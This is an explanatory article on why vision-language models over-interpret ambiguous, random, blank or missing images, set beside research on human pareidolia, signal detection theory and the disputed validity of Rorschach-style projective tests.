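# Vision-language models that see meaning in ambiguous and random images

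## What a vision-language model does with an image, and what counts as reading too much into it

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and either answers in text or scores how well different texts match the image. People use these models to caption photographs, search picture collections, read documents and analyse medical scans. A characteristic mistake of these models is to report faces, people, objects or diagnoses in images that contain only a likeness, a texture, random noise or a single flat colour, and sometimes when they have received no image at all. Their answers often show no sign of doubt.

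It can be hard to decide when such an answer is a mistake. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) had vision models classify a pattern in a photograph of wood grain as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. People see a smiling face in the pattern but know that nobody is there. Three of the models answered human. This doesn't show that they took the pattern for a real person, because the category was described as "a human face" and the question was about kinds of face. Whether they read too much into the wood depends on how they arrived at the answer and what they were asked.

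### How a generative model produces an answer

Most of the models that people chat with are generative, meaning they write an answer one piece at a time. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, divides them into a visual encoder, a language model and a part that connects the two. *From Pixels to Words* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes that design as the usual one, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) presents a recent family of open models that follows it. LLaVA, an earlier model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is simple enough to follow from end to end.

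The encoder first cuts the image into small squares, often 16 by 16 pixels. It lists the colour values of each square, multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector (a row of numbers of fixed length) and adds a code for the square's position. Further layers then update each vector with information from all the others. The vector for a dark knot in the wood can then reflect that there is a second knot beside it and a curve below.

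The projector then converts the encoder's output into visual tokens, which are vectors of the same length as those the language model uses for words. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. LLaVA's projector is a single learned matrix W, which turns the encoder's output Z into a sequence of visual tokens H = W·Z. Qwen3-VL instead uses a small two-layer network that combines each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one visual token. Some newer systems, including Gemma 4 12B, drop the pretrained encoder and feed pixel patches almost directly to the language model.

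From there on the language model does what it does with any text. It takes in the visual tokens and the question as one sequence and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A selection rule picks the likeliest token or draws one at random, the chosen token joins the sequence, and the calculation runs again. With v for the visual tokens, q for the question and x₁, x₂, x₃ for the successive tokens of the answer:

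p(answer | v, q) = p(x₁ | v, q) × p(x₂ | v, q, x₁) × p(x₃ | v, q, x₁, x₂) × …

Training adjusts the model's weights so that the answers in the training data get a high probability under this formula.

The formula does not require the answer to depend on v. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) measured how much it does. They trained small models without a pretrained encoder and scored the same text with the real image, with the image's patches shuffled, and with a uniform grey image in its place. The score was the training loss, measured in nats, which falls as a model gives the correct next token a higher probability. On images of documents, one model's loss fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats during training, yet replacing the document with plain grey never raised it by more than 0.11. Nearly all the improvement came from learning the usual patterns of such texts. With a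 pretrained encoder in front of the same language model, the real image cut the loss on documents by 47 percent, so finished products can make use of their images. But a falling loss is weak evidence that a model does so, because its language prior, meaning what it predicts from the words alone, can supply the answer wherever the image contributes little.

The encoder may also shape what reaches the language model. Diao and colleagues argue that encoders trained to match pictures with captions keep high-level meaning and discard texture, local geometry and fine spatial structure. If so, a face seen in wood would come through better than the wood itself. But they use this argument to support a design without an encoder, and measurements by Ge and colleagues count against it. On documents, the arrangement of the image's parts lowered the loss by 0.70 nats with a pretrained encoder and by only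 0.06 without one, though large encoder-free models mostly close that gap. Neither figure comes from look-alike faces, so how much the encoder contributes to false reports of faces is still a guess.

A generative model also has no separate output for "nothing there". The probabilities over its vocabulary always add up to one, and it can decline to answer only by generating words that say so, which it does only where training has made them more probable than a description. Liu and colleagues built the conversational part of LLaVA's training data only from questions with definite answers. Writing one token at a time also compounds early mistakes. After "The image shows a", most of the likely continuations lead to a noun, and the model writes the rest of the description as if that noun were correct.

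### How CLIP chooses from a list

Contrastive models measure how well an image and a text match, and they don't generate text. The best known is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021). It has one encoder for images and one for texts, and both turn their input into a vector in the same space. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each step it received 32,768 pairs and had to predict which text belonged to which image. Training raised the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowered that of the mismatched ones. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1.

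To classify an image, a user writes a list of candidate texts, such as "a human face" and "an animal face". CLIP computes the similarity s between the image and each text, multiplies it by a scale factor a, and turns the results into probabilities:

p(text k) = exp(a·sₖ) / [exp(a·s₁) + exp(a·s₂) + …]

The text with the highest probability wins.

CLIP's percentages depend only on the differences between an image's similarities to the listed texts, so an image that matches every text poorly can still get a high percentage for one of them. With the scale factor at 100, the cap set by Radford and colleagues, an image with a similarity of 0.22 to "a human face" and 0.20 to "an animal face" gets 88 percent for human. An image with similarities of 0.12 and 0.10 gets the same 88 percent. CLIP has no threshold below which it rejects the whole list, and Chen and colleagues use this to explain why it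 answered "human" for patches without a face. Adding "none of the above" to the list helps little, because the phrase doesn't describe anything an image could show.

### From a likeness to no picture at all

Four kinds of input give a model too little evidence, and what counts as a sound answer differs for each. The wood grain really does resemble a face, and viewers can point to shapes where the eyes and mouth would be. A texture or noise image has structure but no figure, and viewers who see something in it may well see different things. A blank image is one colour from edge to edge, so there is nothing to find. In the fourth case, the question refers to an image that never arrived, perhaps because an upload failed.

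A blank image and a missing image are different inputs to the model, though they may seem equivalent to a user. The encoder turns a grey rectangle into the full number of visual tokens, as it does any photograph, which is why Ge and colleagues chose a uniform image for their comparison. Without an image, the language model receives only the question. The model can correctly describe a blank image as plain grey, but if the image is missing, it should reply that there is no image.

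Several words for the resulting errors overlap in the literature:

- *Pareidolia* is seeing a familiar thing, often a face, in an object or pattern that does not contain it.
- *Apophenia* is the wider tendency to find connections or patterns in unrelated or random material, pictures or otherwise. Both words come from the study of people, and when researchers apply them to a model they describe its output, whatever does or does not go on inside.
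- *Hallucination*, in the usage of Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, is generated text that does not fit the image. It may name an absent object, give an object the wrong colour or number, or misstate how two objects relate.
- *Mirage* is the term of Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, for a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. Their reason for a new word is that a hallucination adds false details to a real input, whereas a mirage invents the input.

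*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) extends the term "mirage" to cases where the image is blank or unrelated, such as a scan of the wrong patient, so mirage rates from the two papers do not measure the same thing. The broadest term is over-interpretation, which means reporting content as present when the image does not support it.

### Resemblance reports and presence claims

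A model can mention something absent from an image without over-interpreting it. "It looks like a bat", said of an inkblot, is a resemblance report, which describes the shape of the blot and can be true although no bat is there. "There is a bat in this picture" is a presence claim, and it is false if the picture is a photograph of spilled ink. Someone who asks what a blot might be is asking for resemblance reports, so counting the answer "a bat" as a hallucination would penalise the model for answering the question as asked.

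In English, the same phrase can make a comparison or claim that something is present. "It looks like a bat" is a comparison when said of an inkblot. "It looks like pneumonia", said of a chest X-ray, is a hedged claim that the disease is present, and a patient may be treated because of it. One-word answers are even harder to interpret because they have no verb. Chen and colleagues explain that in the wood-grain test, the answer "human" describes what the pattern looks like and leaves open whether a person is present. A program that counts people in security footage would treat the same word from the same model as a claim that a person is present.

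A model's report of what an image resembles can also be wrong, and when the resemblance is real, the report can be checked against human judgments. For *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024), Hamilton, Stent and colleagues collected about five thousand photographs of accidental faces and had people annotate them. The annotators saw roughly a quarter of the faces as human-like and the rest as animal, cartoon, alien or something else. A model that labels most of them human therefore differs from people in how it describes the resemblance, even if it never states that a person is present. A flat patch of brown has no likeness to report, so there is no human standard for comparison, and "a human face" is unsupported both as a description of resemblance and as a claim that a face is present.

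### Hits, false alarms and the lean towards yes

A count of false reports doesn't show whether a model is unable to tell images with a face from images without one, or can tell them apart quite well but still leans towards yes. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, separates these two cases. It sorts a model's answers to a set of images, some of which contain the target, into four outcomes. A yes is a *hit* if the target is there and a *false alarm* if it is not; a no is a *miss* if the target is there and a *correct rejection* if it is not. Two rates fully describe the results: H, the share of target images that get a yes, and F, the share of images without the target that get a yes.

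Schmidt (2013), in *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds*, describes the model of the observer behind these terms. Each image produces some amount of internal evidence for the target, and the amount fluctuates. Images with the target produce more on average, but the two distributions overlap. The observer answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds a criterion. A stricter criterion lowers false alarms at the expense of hits, and a more lenient one raises both. The ability to separate the two distributions is the sensitivity, d′, and the placement of the criterion is c:

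d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion and returns the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has that proportion of the curve's area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(0.5) = 0. Similarly, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Both formulas follow if the two distributions are bell curves of equal width. Suppose the curve for images without the target is centred at 0, the curve for images with it is centred at d′, and the criterion is at some point k. The area of the first curve beyond k is F, so z(F) = −k. The area of the second curve beyond k is H, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d′, the distance between the curves in standard deviations. The formula for c gives k − d′/2, the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the curves. A value of zero is neutral, a positive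 value means the observer requires more evidence before saying yes, and a negative value means the observer leans towards saying yes.

In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to models that had to judge whether two photographs showed the same individual animal. Accuracy alone would have misled them because half the pairs matched, so a model that always answers yes scores 50 percent, the same as one that guesses at random. Both have a d′ of zero, but the first has a strongly negative c. Because z has no finite value at 0 or 1, they first applied a log-linear correction, which adds half a yes to each count and one trial to each total. A bias toward yes is common enough to matter, and the survey by Bai and colleagues describes models that tend to answer yes even when the correct answer is no.

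The theory needs care when applied to a model. A person may answer differently on seeing the same faint image twice, but a model that always picks the most likely token will normally repeat its answer. The variation in evidence therefore has to come from differences among the images, and a hundred runs of such a model on one grey square count as a single observation.

H and F also depend on which images count as containing the target. Answering yes for the patch of wood grain is a false alarm if the question is whether a person is present, but a hit if the question is whether the pattern looks like a face.

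## Why people see faces and figures in noise

People also see faces in wood grain, clouds and random dots. The usual explanation has three parts. The viewer has a template, a rough stored pattern of a face with dark patches where the eyes and mouth belong, and some part of the image weakly matches it. Whether the viewer reports a face depends on their criterion, which is the amount of evidence they need to say yes. A viewer who expects faces will accept a poorer match.

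Signal detection theory can put numbers on the effect of expectation. Suppose a share p of the images contains a face and the observer wants to be right as often as possible. The observer should then say yes whenever a face is the likelier source of the evidence, allowing for how common faces are. With two bell curves of equal width, this places the criterion at

k = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where k counts standard deviations above the centre of the curve for images without a face. An observer with a d′ of 1 who believes that half the images contain a face should set k at 0.5, and will report a face in 31 percent of pure noise images. If the same observer believes that only one image in ten contains a face, k rises to 2.7 and false reports fall to about 0.35 percent. The observer's eyesight is the same in both cases.

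### How averaged noise reveals the template

In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns (2003) found a way to make the template visible. They showed people white noise, in which every pixel varies randomly and independently. Observers looked for the letter S in one experiment and for a smile on a face with no mouth in another. The noise contained neither, yet the observers firmly believed that they saw them. According to Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Faces in the mist*, the experiments relied on a few dedicated observers who completed several sessions with only verbal instructions about what to look for.

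The method is a form of reverse correlation. The experimenter averages all the noise images to which the observer answered yes, pixel by pixel, does the same for those answered no, and subtracts one average from the other. If the observer pressed keys at random, both averages would be the same flat grey and the difference would be blank, as a post on cogsci.nl explains. But if the observer says yes slightly more often when the area where a left eye would be is dark, that area comes out darker in the yes average.

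A simple model shows why the result is the template. Suppose the observer multiplies each pixel of the image by the matching pixel of a template t, adds up the products, and says yes when the total exceeds k. If the pixels have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and t has length 1, then on average

(mean of yes images) − (mean of no images) = t × φ(k) / [Φ(k)(1 − Φ(k))]

Here Φ(k) is the share of the area under the standard bell curve to the left of k, and φ(k) is the curve's height at k. The fraction is a single positive number, so it changes only the picture's contrast. A strict observer and a lenient one with the same template therefore produce the same pattern. Reverse correlation can recover what people look for, but we can't tell from the pattern how readily they say yes.

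It is also slow, because the leftover randomness in each pixel shrinks only with the square root of the number of images. Methods that use noise alone typically need thousands of trials from each person, according to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (2022). Later versions lay the noise over a blurred face and need only several hundred trials, but the real face then influences people's answers.

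Rieth and colleagues also used pure noise, but divided the trials among 699 students. The students first practised on images, half of which contained a face (or, in one of the three experiments, a letter). They then judged 480 images made only of dark blobs. For letters, the averaged answers showed dark patches near the centre. For faces, they showed scattered patches with no obvious structure. When the experimenters drew an oval on every image, dark areas appeared roughly where the eyes, nose and mouth belong. Rieth and colleagues think that without the oval, people saw face-like patterns all over the image, and averaging blurred them out. They could not rule out that each person instead kept looking in a different favourite spot. In either case, a shapeless average doesn't prove that the observers had no template.

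Experience seems to shape what people look for. In *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2014) generated 150,000 random points in the feature spaces that computer vision systems use, turned them back into images, and asked online workers which ones looked like a car. The average of the images they chose resembled a car on a dark road. When workers looked for sports balls, the average was red for workers in India and orange or brown for workers in the United States. The researchers suggest that the Indian workers had cricket balls in mind and the American workers basketballs or American footballs. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Templates made this way also picked out real objects in photographs better than chance. For televisions, the average precision, a measure of how well a ranking puts the right photographs first, was 23.8 percent,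 compared with 2.6 percent by chance.

The same procedure works on some artificial neural networks. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, fed a million white noise images to a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2 percent accuracy. Like CLIP, this network could not answer "none of these", so it assigned a digit to every image. They then averaged the images assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to read as digits. The network classified most of the noise images as 8, perhaps because an 8 shares much of its structure with other digits.

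Borji and Lin take the readable averages as a hint that such networks extract features the way human vision does. Their other results make this doubtful. A simpler classifier's averages did not look like digits to a person, yet when used as templates they classified 47.6 percent of real digits correctly, compared with 25.8 percent for the readable averages. The averages from a network trained on small colour photographs did not resemble their objects either. When a large network sorted a million images of partly structured noise into a thousand object categories, 564 categories received no images. Reverse correlation can reveal a network's biases, but a person may not be able to recognise them by eye.

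### How expectation lowers the bar

The study by Rieth and colleagues shows how far the criterion can move. In practice rounds of their first face experiment, when half the images contained an easily visible face, participants reported a face in 5 percent of the pure noise images. The experimenters then removed the faces without telling participants, and encouraged them to answer yes about half the time. False reports rose to 29 percent in the last practice round and 39 percent in the main part. If the evidence from the noise stayed the same, the criterion fell from about 1.6 standard deviations above the noise average to about 0.3. These figures exclude participants who made fewer than five false reports; with everyone included, the rate in the main part was 32 percent.

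Some of those answers were surely guesses, since participants were told to answer yes if there "could be" a face and saw each image for at most 0.6 seconds. But guessing alone would not have produced the pattern of eyes, nose and mouth, and most participants said afterwards that they were convinced some images had contained targets.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Seeing Jesus in toast*, combined this kind of test with brain scans. Participants saw pure noise but believed that half the images contained faces or letters. They reported faces in 34 percent of the images and letters in 38 percent, according to CBS News. The study focused on the fusiform face area, a region on each side of the brain that responds more to faces than to most other objects. The left one was more active when people reported a face or a letter, and the Association for Psychological Science's *A Closer Look at the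 Face in Your Toast* describes the right one as having a special role in seeing illusory faces. On this account, the frontal cortex generates an expectation that biases how the face area interprets weak signals from the eyes.

The scans are consistent with that account but don't prove it. As Rieth and colleagues point out, the fusiform face area also becomes active when people imagine a face or wait for one, so its activity doesn't show whether a participant saw a face in the noise or only thought of one. In *Face pareidolia is enhanced by 40 Hz transcranial alternating current stimulation*, Palmisano, Chiarantoni and colleagues (2023) tried to alter brain activity directly. They passed a weak current through the scalps of healthy volunteers, over face-sensitive and frontal areas, and gave them Liu and colleagues' test. The current did not change how often people reported faces in the noise.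 In a different test, which used scrambled black-and-white photographs of faces, people correctly rejected 53 percent of the scrambled images after receiving the current, compared with 63 percent after a sham treatment.

A lenient criterion may not explain why some people report more faces than others. *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness* (2020) ruled out both sensitivity and response bias as explanations for the pattern of face reports in its opening experiments. However, *Image type reveals evolutionarily shaped perceptual and conceptual mechanisms of pareidolia* (Göbel, Camenzind and colleagues, 2026) cites 2013 work by Riekki and colleagues in which people with paranormal or religious beliefs had a more lenient criterion and more false alarms than sceptics. The evidence that the criterion matters is stronger in experiments that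 change what people expect than in comparisons between people.

### Parts and arrangement

People's reports of seeing a face depend on a template that includes the layout of a face as well as its parts. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) compared people's ratings with the activity of face cells in monkeys, neurons that respond more to faces than to other things. They showed eight macaques 100 photographs of objects with an illusory face and 100 of matching objects without one. The face cells responded more strongly to the illusory faces.

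The researchers then cut each image into quarters and shuffled the pieces, which kept the "eyes" and "mouth" but destroyed their arrangement. People rated how easily they could see a face on a scale from 0 to 10, giving the intact images 7.2, the shuffled ones 1.8, and the unshuffled matching objects 0.9. Those who said they had never tried to mentally reassemble the pieces also gave the shuffled images 0.9. After shuffling, the difference between illusory faces and matching objects, measured as d′, fell to 15 percent of its original size in people's ratings, compared with 37 percent in the face cells of one brain region and 57 percent in those of another.

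The quarters that contained the "eyes", shown on their own, accounted for 75 to 78 percent of the cells' preference for illusory faces, but the figure for people's ratings was 15.5 percent. A cell's response to two dark holes in a belt is therefore not a sign that anyone sees a face there. However, this compares monkeys' cells with people's ratings, and the monkeys could not report what they saw.

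Turning an image upside down also disturbs the arrangement while keeping all the parts. In *Face pareidolia in male schizophrenia* (Romagnano, Sokolov and colleagues, 2022), healthy men reported seeing a face in 63 percent of face-like photographs shown upright and 32 percent shown inverted, compared with 51 and 41 percent for men with schizophrenia. The men with schizophrenia had lower sensitivity (a d′ of 0.31 against 0.93), but their criterion did not differ measurably from that of the healthy men. People can therefore report fewer illusory faces because they respond less to a face-like layout, without being more cautious about saying yes.

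A healthy brain seems to correct its first impression quickly. In *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020) recorded brain responses to illusory faces and to matching objects. According to a summary by Göbel and colleagues, the response to an illusory face closely resembled the response to a real face at about 100 milliseconds, but was indistinguishable from the response to an ordinary object by about 250 milliseconds. This may be why someone can see a face in a handbag without mistaking the handbag for a person.

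### Does losing control make people see more?

Motivation might also lead people to find patterns. In *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception*, Whitson and Galinsky (2008) reported six experiments in which people who lacked control saw more images in noise, more false correlations in stock market information, and more conspiracies and superstitious connections in stories. In one experiment, participants first wrote about a situation in which they had no control (Medical Xpress, 2008). Giving people a chance to affirm their values weakened the effect, and Whitson and Galinsky concluded that a need for structure explained all these errors.

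Van Elk and Lodder (2018) later ran seven experiments, reported in *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, and found no effect in any of them. Their Bayesian analysis favoured the conclusion that there is no effect. When they repeated an earlier meta-analysis, they found a fairly small effect and strong evidence of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results had been more likely to be published.

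However, van Elk and Lodder measured magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and the detection of other agents, and did not repeat the original test with images in noise. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* (2024) similarly reports that most replication attempts in the literature changed either how they threatened control or which outcome they measured. A small follow-up, *Lacking Control* (2011), did count images. People who lacked control in bad circumstances perceived more illusory patterns, but in good circumstances they saw many fewer images than people with full control. The original finding about noise still lacks a convincing direct test, and the method's weak record is a good reason not to build on it.

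### Seeing a likeness and claiming a presence

How many things people report in an image depends heavily on whether they are asked what it resembles or what is actually there. Göbel and colleagues asked about resemblance. They showed 81 healthy adults three photographs and one white noise image each, for five minutes per image. Participants were told to let their imagination run free and draw everything they could see. They drew a median of nine things per image, with individual counts ranging from 2 to 42. The counts did not differ significantly between noise and photographs, though the time needed to draw may have limited both.

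Animals made up nearly 40 percent of all reports, but the type of image affected what people saw. Natural things, a category that included people and faces, accounted for 75 percent of reports on photographs and 59 percent on noise. Human-made things accounted for 15 percent on photographs and 28 percent on noise. Göbel and colleagues suggest that the shapes in a photograph steer people towards natural forms, whereas people rely more on their stored concepts when they look at noise. But the two kinds of image also differed in colour and in the size of their features, so we can't tell from the study which difference mattered.

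Doctors can use the Pareidolia Test to look for signs of dementia with Lewy bodies, a common form of dementia in which many patients have visual hallucinations. In *The Pareidolia Test*, Mamiya, Nishio and colleagues (2016) gave a short version to 52 patients with this disease, 52 with Alzheimer's disease and 20 healthy people. The average age in each group was about 79. The noise part has 40 black-and-white images, 32 without a face and 8 with one. After three practice images, the person has up to 30 seconds per image to say whether a face is present and to point to it. The examiner gives no feedback, and the score is the number of the 32 face-free images in which the person reports a face.

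In the scene part, the person describes what is in ten blurred photographs. If they say "It looks like X", the examiner asks whether X is actually in the picture or whether something there only looks similar. Only a claim that X is there counts as an error. The combined score is the total number of images with errors across both parts.

| Average per person | Healthy | Alzheimer's disease | Dementia with Lewy bodies |
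|---|---|---|---|
| False faces in noise (of 32 images) | 0.2 | 1.1 | 7.3 |
| Real faces missed in noise (of 8) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Scenes with a false object (of 10) | 0.2 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Combined score (of 42) | 0.3 | 2.4 | 11.1 |

Healthy people falsely reported a face in fewer than 1 percent of the noise images without a face. Together with the nine likenesses per image in the drawing study, this shows that healthy people notice resemblances easily but seldom say that the thing is really there.

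The contrast with the 34 percent in the study by Liu and colleagues is large, but the two tests differ. In the Pareidolia Test, people had plenty of time, and the real faces were clear enough for the healthy group to find nearly all of them. Liu and colleagues told their participants to expect a face in half the images, but none contained a real one for comparison. The 5 percent in the early practice rounds of Rieth and colleagues, when real faces were still easy to find, suggests that having real faces for comparison matters a good deal.

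The group averages allow a rough estimate of d′ and c for the patients. Alzheimer's patients had a d′ of about 3.4 and a c of about 0.1, while patients with Lewy body dementia had a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about −0.1. These estimates suggest that the Lewy body patients' main difficulty was telling faces from noise, and that a slight bias towards answering yes added to it. The number of false reports varied widely among these patients, with a mean of 7.3 and a standard deviation of 8.4. Those who had hallucinations made 8.6 false reports on average, and those without made 2.4.

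Mamiya and colleagues propose treating a combined score of 5 or more as indicating Lewy body dementia rather than Alzheimer's disease. In their sample, 81 percent of the Lewy body patients and 8 percent of the Alzheimer's patients scored 5 or more. They propose a cut-off of 3 for distinguishing Lewy body patients from healthy people. They warn against applying either cut-off mechanically, because the groups were small and covered only a few conditions.

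When different examiners repeated the test about a month later, reliability was 0.82 for the noise part but only 0.50 for the scene part, where 1 is perfect agreement. Examiners who scored the same video recordings agreed almost perfectly, so Mamiya and colleagues suspect that the inconsistency came from fluctuations in the patients' condition and differences in how examiners gave the instructions. They describe the question, whether a thing is there or just looks like it, only for the scene part. In *Structural MRI study of Pareidolia and Visual Hallucinations in Drug–Naïve Parkinson's disease* (2024), examiners also asked it in the noise part. An answer such as "It looks like a face" may therefore count as an error in one study but not in another.

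## Projective tests and the dispute over what they measure

In a projective test, an examiner shows someone an ambiguous picture, asks what it might be or what is happening in it, and draws conclusions about the person from the answer. The Pareidolia Test counts reporting a face that isn't there as an error, but projective tests have no errors of that kind. Psychologists have argued for most of a century about which conclusions about the person the answers can support.

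### From perception to personality

Hermann Rorschach, a Swiss psychiatrist, published his ten symmetrical inkblots in 1921, five in black and white and five containing colour. According to *Stimulus Features of the Object Relations Technique Affecting the Linguistic Qualities*, he first called them a "form interpretation test". He thought people showed intelligence and a grip on reality when what they reported seeing matched the outlines of the blots.

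Christiana Morgan and Henry Murray introduced the Thematic Apperception Test in 1935. Most of its 31 cards show ambiguous social scenes, such as a young woman grabbing the shoulders of a young man who seems to be pulling away. The person taking the test tells a story about each scene, including what led up to it, what is happening, what will happen next, and what the characters think and feel. Murray assumed that people usually identify with the main character. One card is blank, so nothing in a story about it can come from the picture. Such a story is still not a false report, because the examiner asked for a story.

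In 1939 Lawrence Frank gave such methods a shared rationale, the projective hypothesis. It holds that people project parts of their personality into an unstructured stimulus when they make sense of it, so an examiner can infer their personality from their answers. *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques* (Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb, 2000) separates two versions. In Freud's version, people unconsciously attribute their own negative traits to others, and laboratory studies offer little support for the idea that this is a defence against anxiety. The weaker version is that personality, needs and experience influence how people interpret ambiguous things. Few psychologists dispute that, and the red balls that Indian workers picked out of random images may be an example. But an examiner can't tell from this which answer goes with which trait.

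By the early 1970s, American psychologists were using five rival systems to score the inkblots. John Exner published his Comprehensive System in 1974 to replace them, with detailed rules and norms, which are scores from ordinary people for comparison. After Exner died in 2006, his heirs decided not to develop it further, and members of his research council built a successor, the Rorschach Performance Assessment System (R-PAS). Two of its developers, Mihura and Meyer, explain how it works and defend it in *Introduction to R-PAS* (2018).

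### How an examiner scores one answer

The examiner hands over a card, asks "What might this be?" and writes down the answer word for word. The examiner then asks a second round of questions, called the inquiry in older systems and the clarification phase in R-PAS. According to *Can static Rorschach stimuli perceived as in motion affect corticospinal excitability?*, these questions are meant to resolve ambiguities so that the examiner can code the answer.

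Suppose someone looks at the first card and says "a bat". In the second round they point to the whole blot, trace the wings and mention that it is black. The examiner would score the answer like this:

| Part of the score | What the examiner wants to know | Score for this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Which part of the blot did the person use? | The whole blot |
| Determinants | What made it look like that? | Its shape and its black colour |
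| Content | What sort of thing is it? | An animal |
| Form quality | Does the shape support the answer? | Ordinary, the best level |

If the person had mentioned only the wings, the examiner would have coded shape alone. The inquiry is needed because the word "bat" doesn't show what the person was responding to. But the examiner is asking for reasons, and people may think of some of them only when asked. The inquiry also differs from the question in the Pareidolia Test, because the examiner never asks whether a bat is really there.

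These codes stay close to what the person said and pointed to, but the interpretations go much further. In R-PAS, mentioning black, grey or white suggests that a person is drawn to dreary and gloomy things, even though the blot in this case is black.

Form quality has three levels in R-PAS. An ordinary answer is common, easy to see and accurate. An unusual answer is less common but still fits the shape reasonably well. A minus answer is distorted, and the shape doesn't support it. Examiners look up the reported object in tables and extrapolate when it isn't listed, which students find difficult. They then divide the number of answers at each level by the total. Someone who gives 12 ordinary, 5 unusual and 3 minus answers scores 60, 25 and 15 percent.

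This makes form quality a human standard for judging reports of resemblance, since "a bat" can describe one blot better than another. But the levels combine how well an answer fits with how many people give it. Mihura and Meyer note that Scandinavians report Christmas elves on the second card and people in the American Southwest report totem poles on the sixth. They say countries differ in such images but not in how well people's answers fit the blots.

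Scorers don't always agree about fit. Lilienfeld and colleagues describe a study by Acklin and colleagues (2000), in which two graduate students with advanced training scored the same records under the Comprehensive System. Median agreement across about 95 scores was in the low .80s, where 1 is perfect. Agreement on the share of distorted answers was lower, at .62 in one sample and .66 in the other. Acklin and colleagues considered anything above .60 acceptable. Lilienfeld and colleagues accept that level for comparing groups, but doubt that examiners should use scores below .80 to assess individual patients.

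### Scorers who see links that aren't there

Scorers may all agree about what an answer means and still be wrong. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes two experiments by Loren and Jean Chapman. The first, from 1967, used a test in which patients draw a person. The Chapmans asked clinical psychologists which features of a drawing go with which traits. Ninety-one percent said that unusual eyes indicate suspiciousness, and 82 percent said that a large or emphasised head indicates intelligence. Many earlier studies had not found such links.

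The Chapmans then showed students a series of drawings, each with two statements about the person who drew it, for instance that he was suspicious of other people. The Chapmans had assigned the statements at random, so no feature of the drawings correlated with any trait. The students still reported the same links as the clinicians.

In 1969 the Chapmans repeated the experiment with inkblots and homosexuality, which American psychiatry then classified as a disorder. Most clinicians named certain answers as signs of homosexuality, including those that mentioned feminine clothing or genitals. Students then studied Rorschach records paired with personality statements and reported seeing the same signs, although the records and statements were again statistically unrelated.

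Part of the explanation is that some ideas simply seem to belong together, such as eyes and suspicion. Another part is how people count. Imagine an examiner who has seen 160 patients:

| | Patients with the symptom | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the supposed sign | 10 | 30 |
| Did not give it | 30 | 90 |

A quarter of the patients who gave the sign have the symptom, and so do a quarter of those who didn't, so the sign doesn't help predict the symptom. But as Watts and colleagues explain, people pay most attention to the top left cell, the ten patients who had both. Those patients are memorable and confirm what the examiner expected, while the 90 who had neither are easy to forget.

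Training may not stop people from seeing links that aren't there. Dowling and Graham (1976) ran a similar experiment with the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire about personality and symptoms. They paired the names of its scales with descriptions of behaviour so that no description was linked to any particular scale. Undergraduates still reported links for six of the ten descriptions, and graduate students who had taken a course on the MMPI did so for nine.

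In the 1950s and 1960s, defenders of the Rorschach often appealed to clinical experience. The Chapmans' experiments make that a weak defence, because an examiner could feel just as sure of a worthless sign as of a good one. The experiments don't prove that every sign is worthless. Only a comparison of people with and without the trait can settle that, preferably with scorers who don't know which people have it. Hooker had already tried to arrange such a comparison in *The adjustment of the male overt homosexual* (1957). She matched 30 homosexual men with 30 heterosexual men for age, education and IQ, partly so that clinicians could judge the men without knowing which group each belonged to. Anyone who reads a personality into a language model's answers to inkblots needs a similar blind comparison.

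### The dispute over validity

Lilienfeld and colleagues assessed the research support for individual Rorschach scores rather than for the test as a whole. They counted a score as supported if several rigorous studies by independent groups had consistently linked it to a symptom, disorder, behaviour or trait. A few scores came close to meeting this standard, including measures of disordered thinking, dependency and the outlook for therapy, but the large majority did not. Independent researchers usually found no significant relation between Exner's depression index and a diagnosis of depression.

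They also objected that a score could separate two groups in a study and still be nearly useless in a clinic. Suppose 80 percent of people with a condition give a particular answer, and so do 20 percent of people without it. If a study recruits equal numbers from each group, 80 percent of those who give the answer have the condition. In a clinic where only 5 percent of patients have it, the figure drops to 17 percent.

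Another problem is that talkative people could seem more disturbed because they give more answers. Someone who gives 28 answers has twice as many chances to mention something aggressive or morbid as someone who gives 14. Among psychiatric patients, the number of answers correlated with several of Exner's indexes of disturbance, from .25 for the suicide index to .60 for the hypervigilance index.

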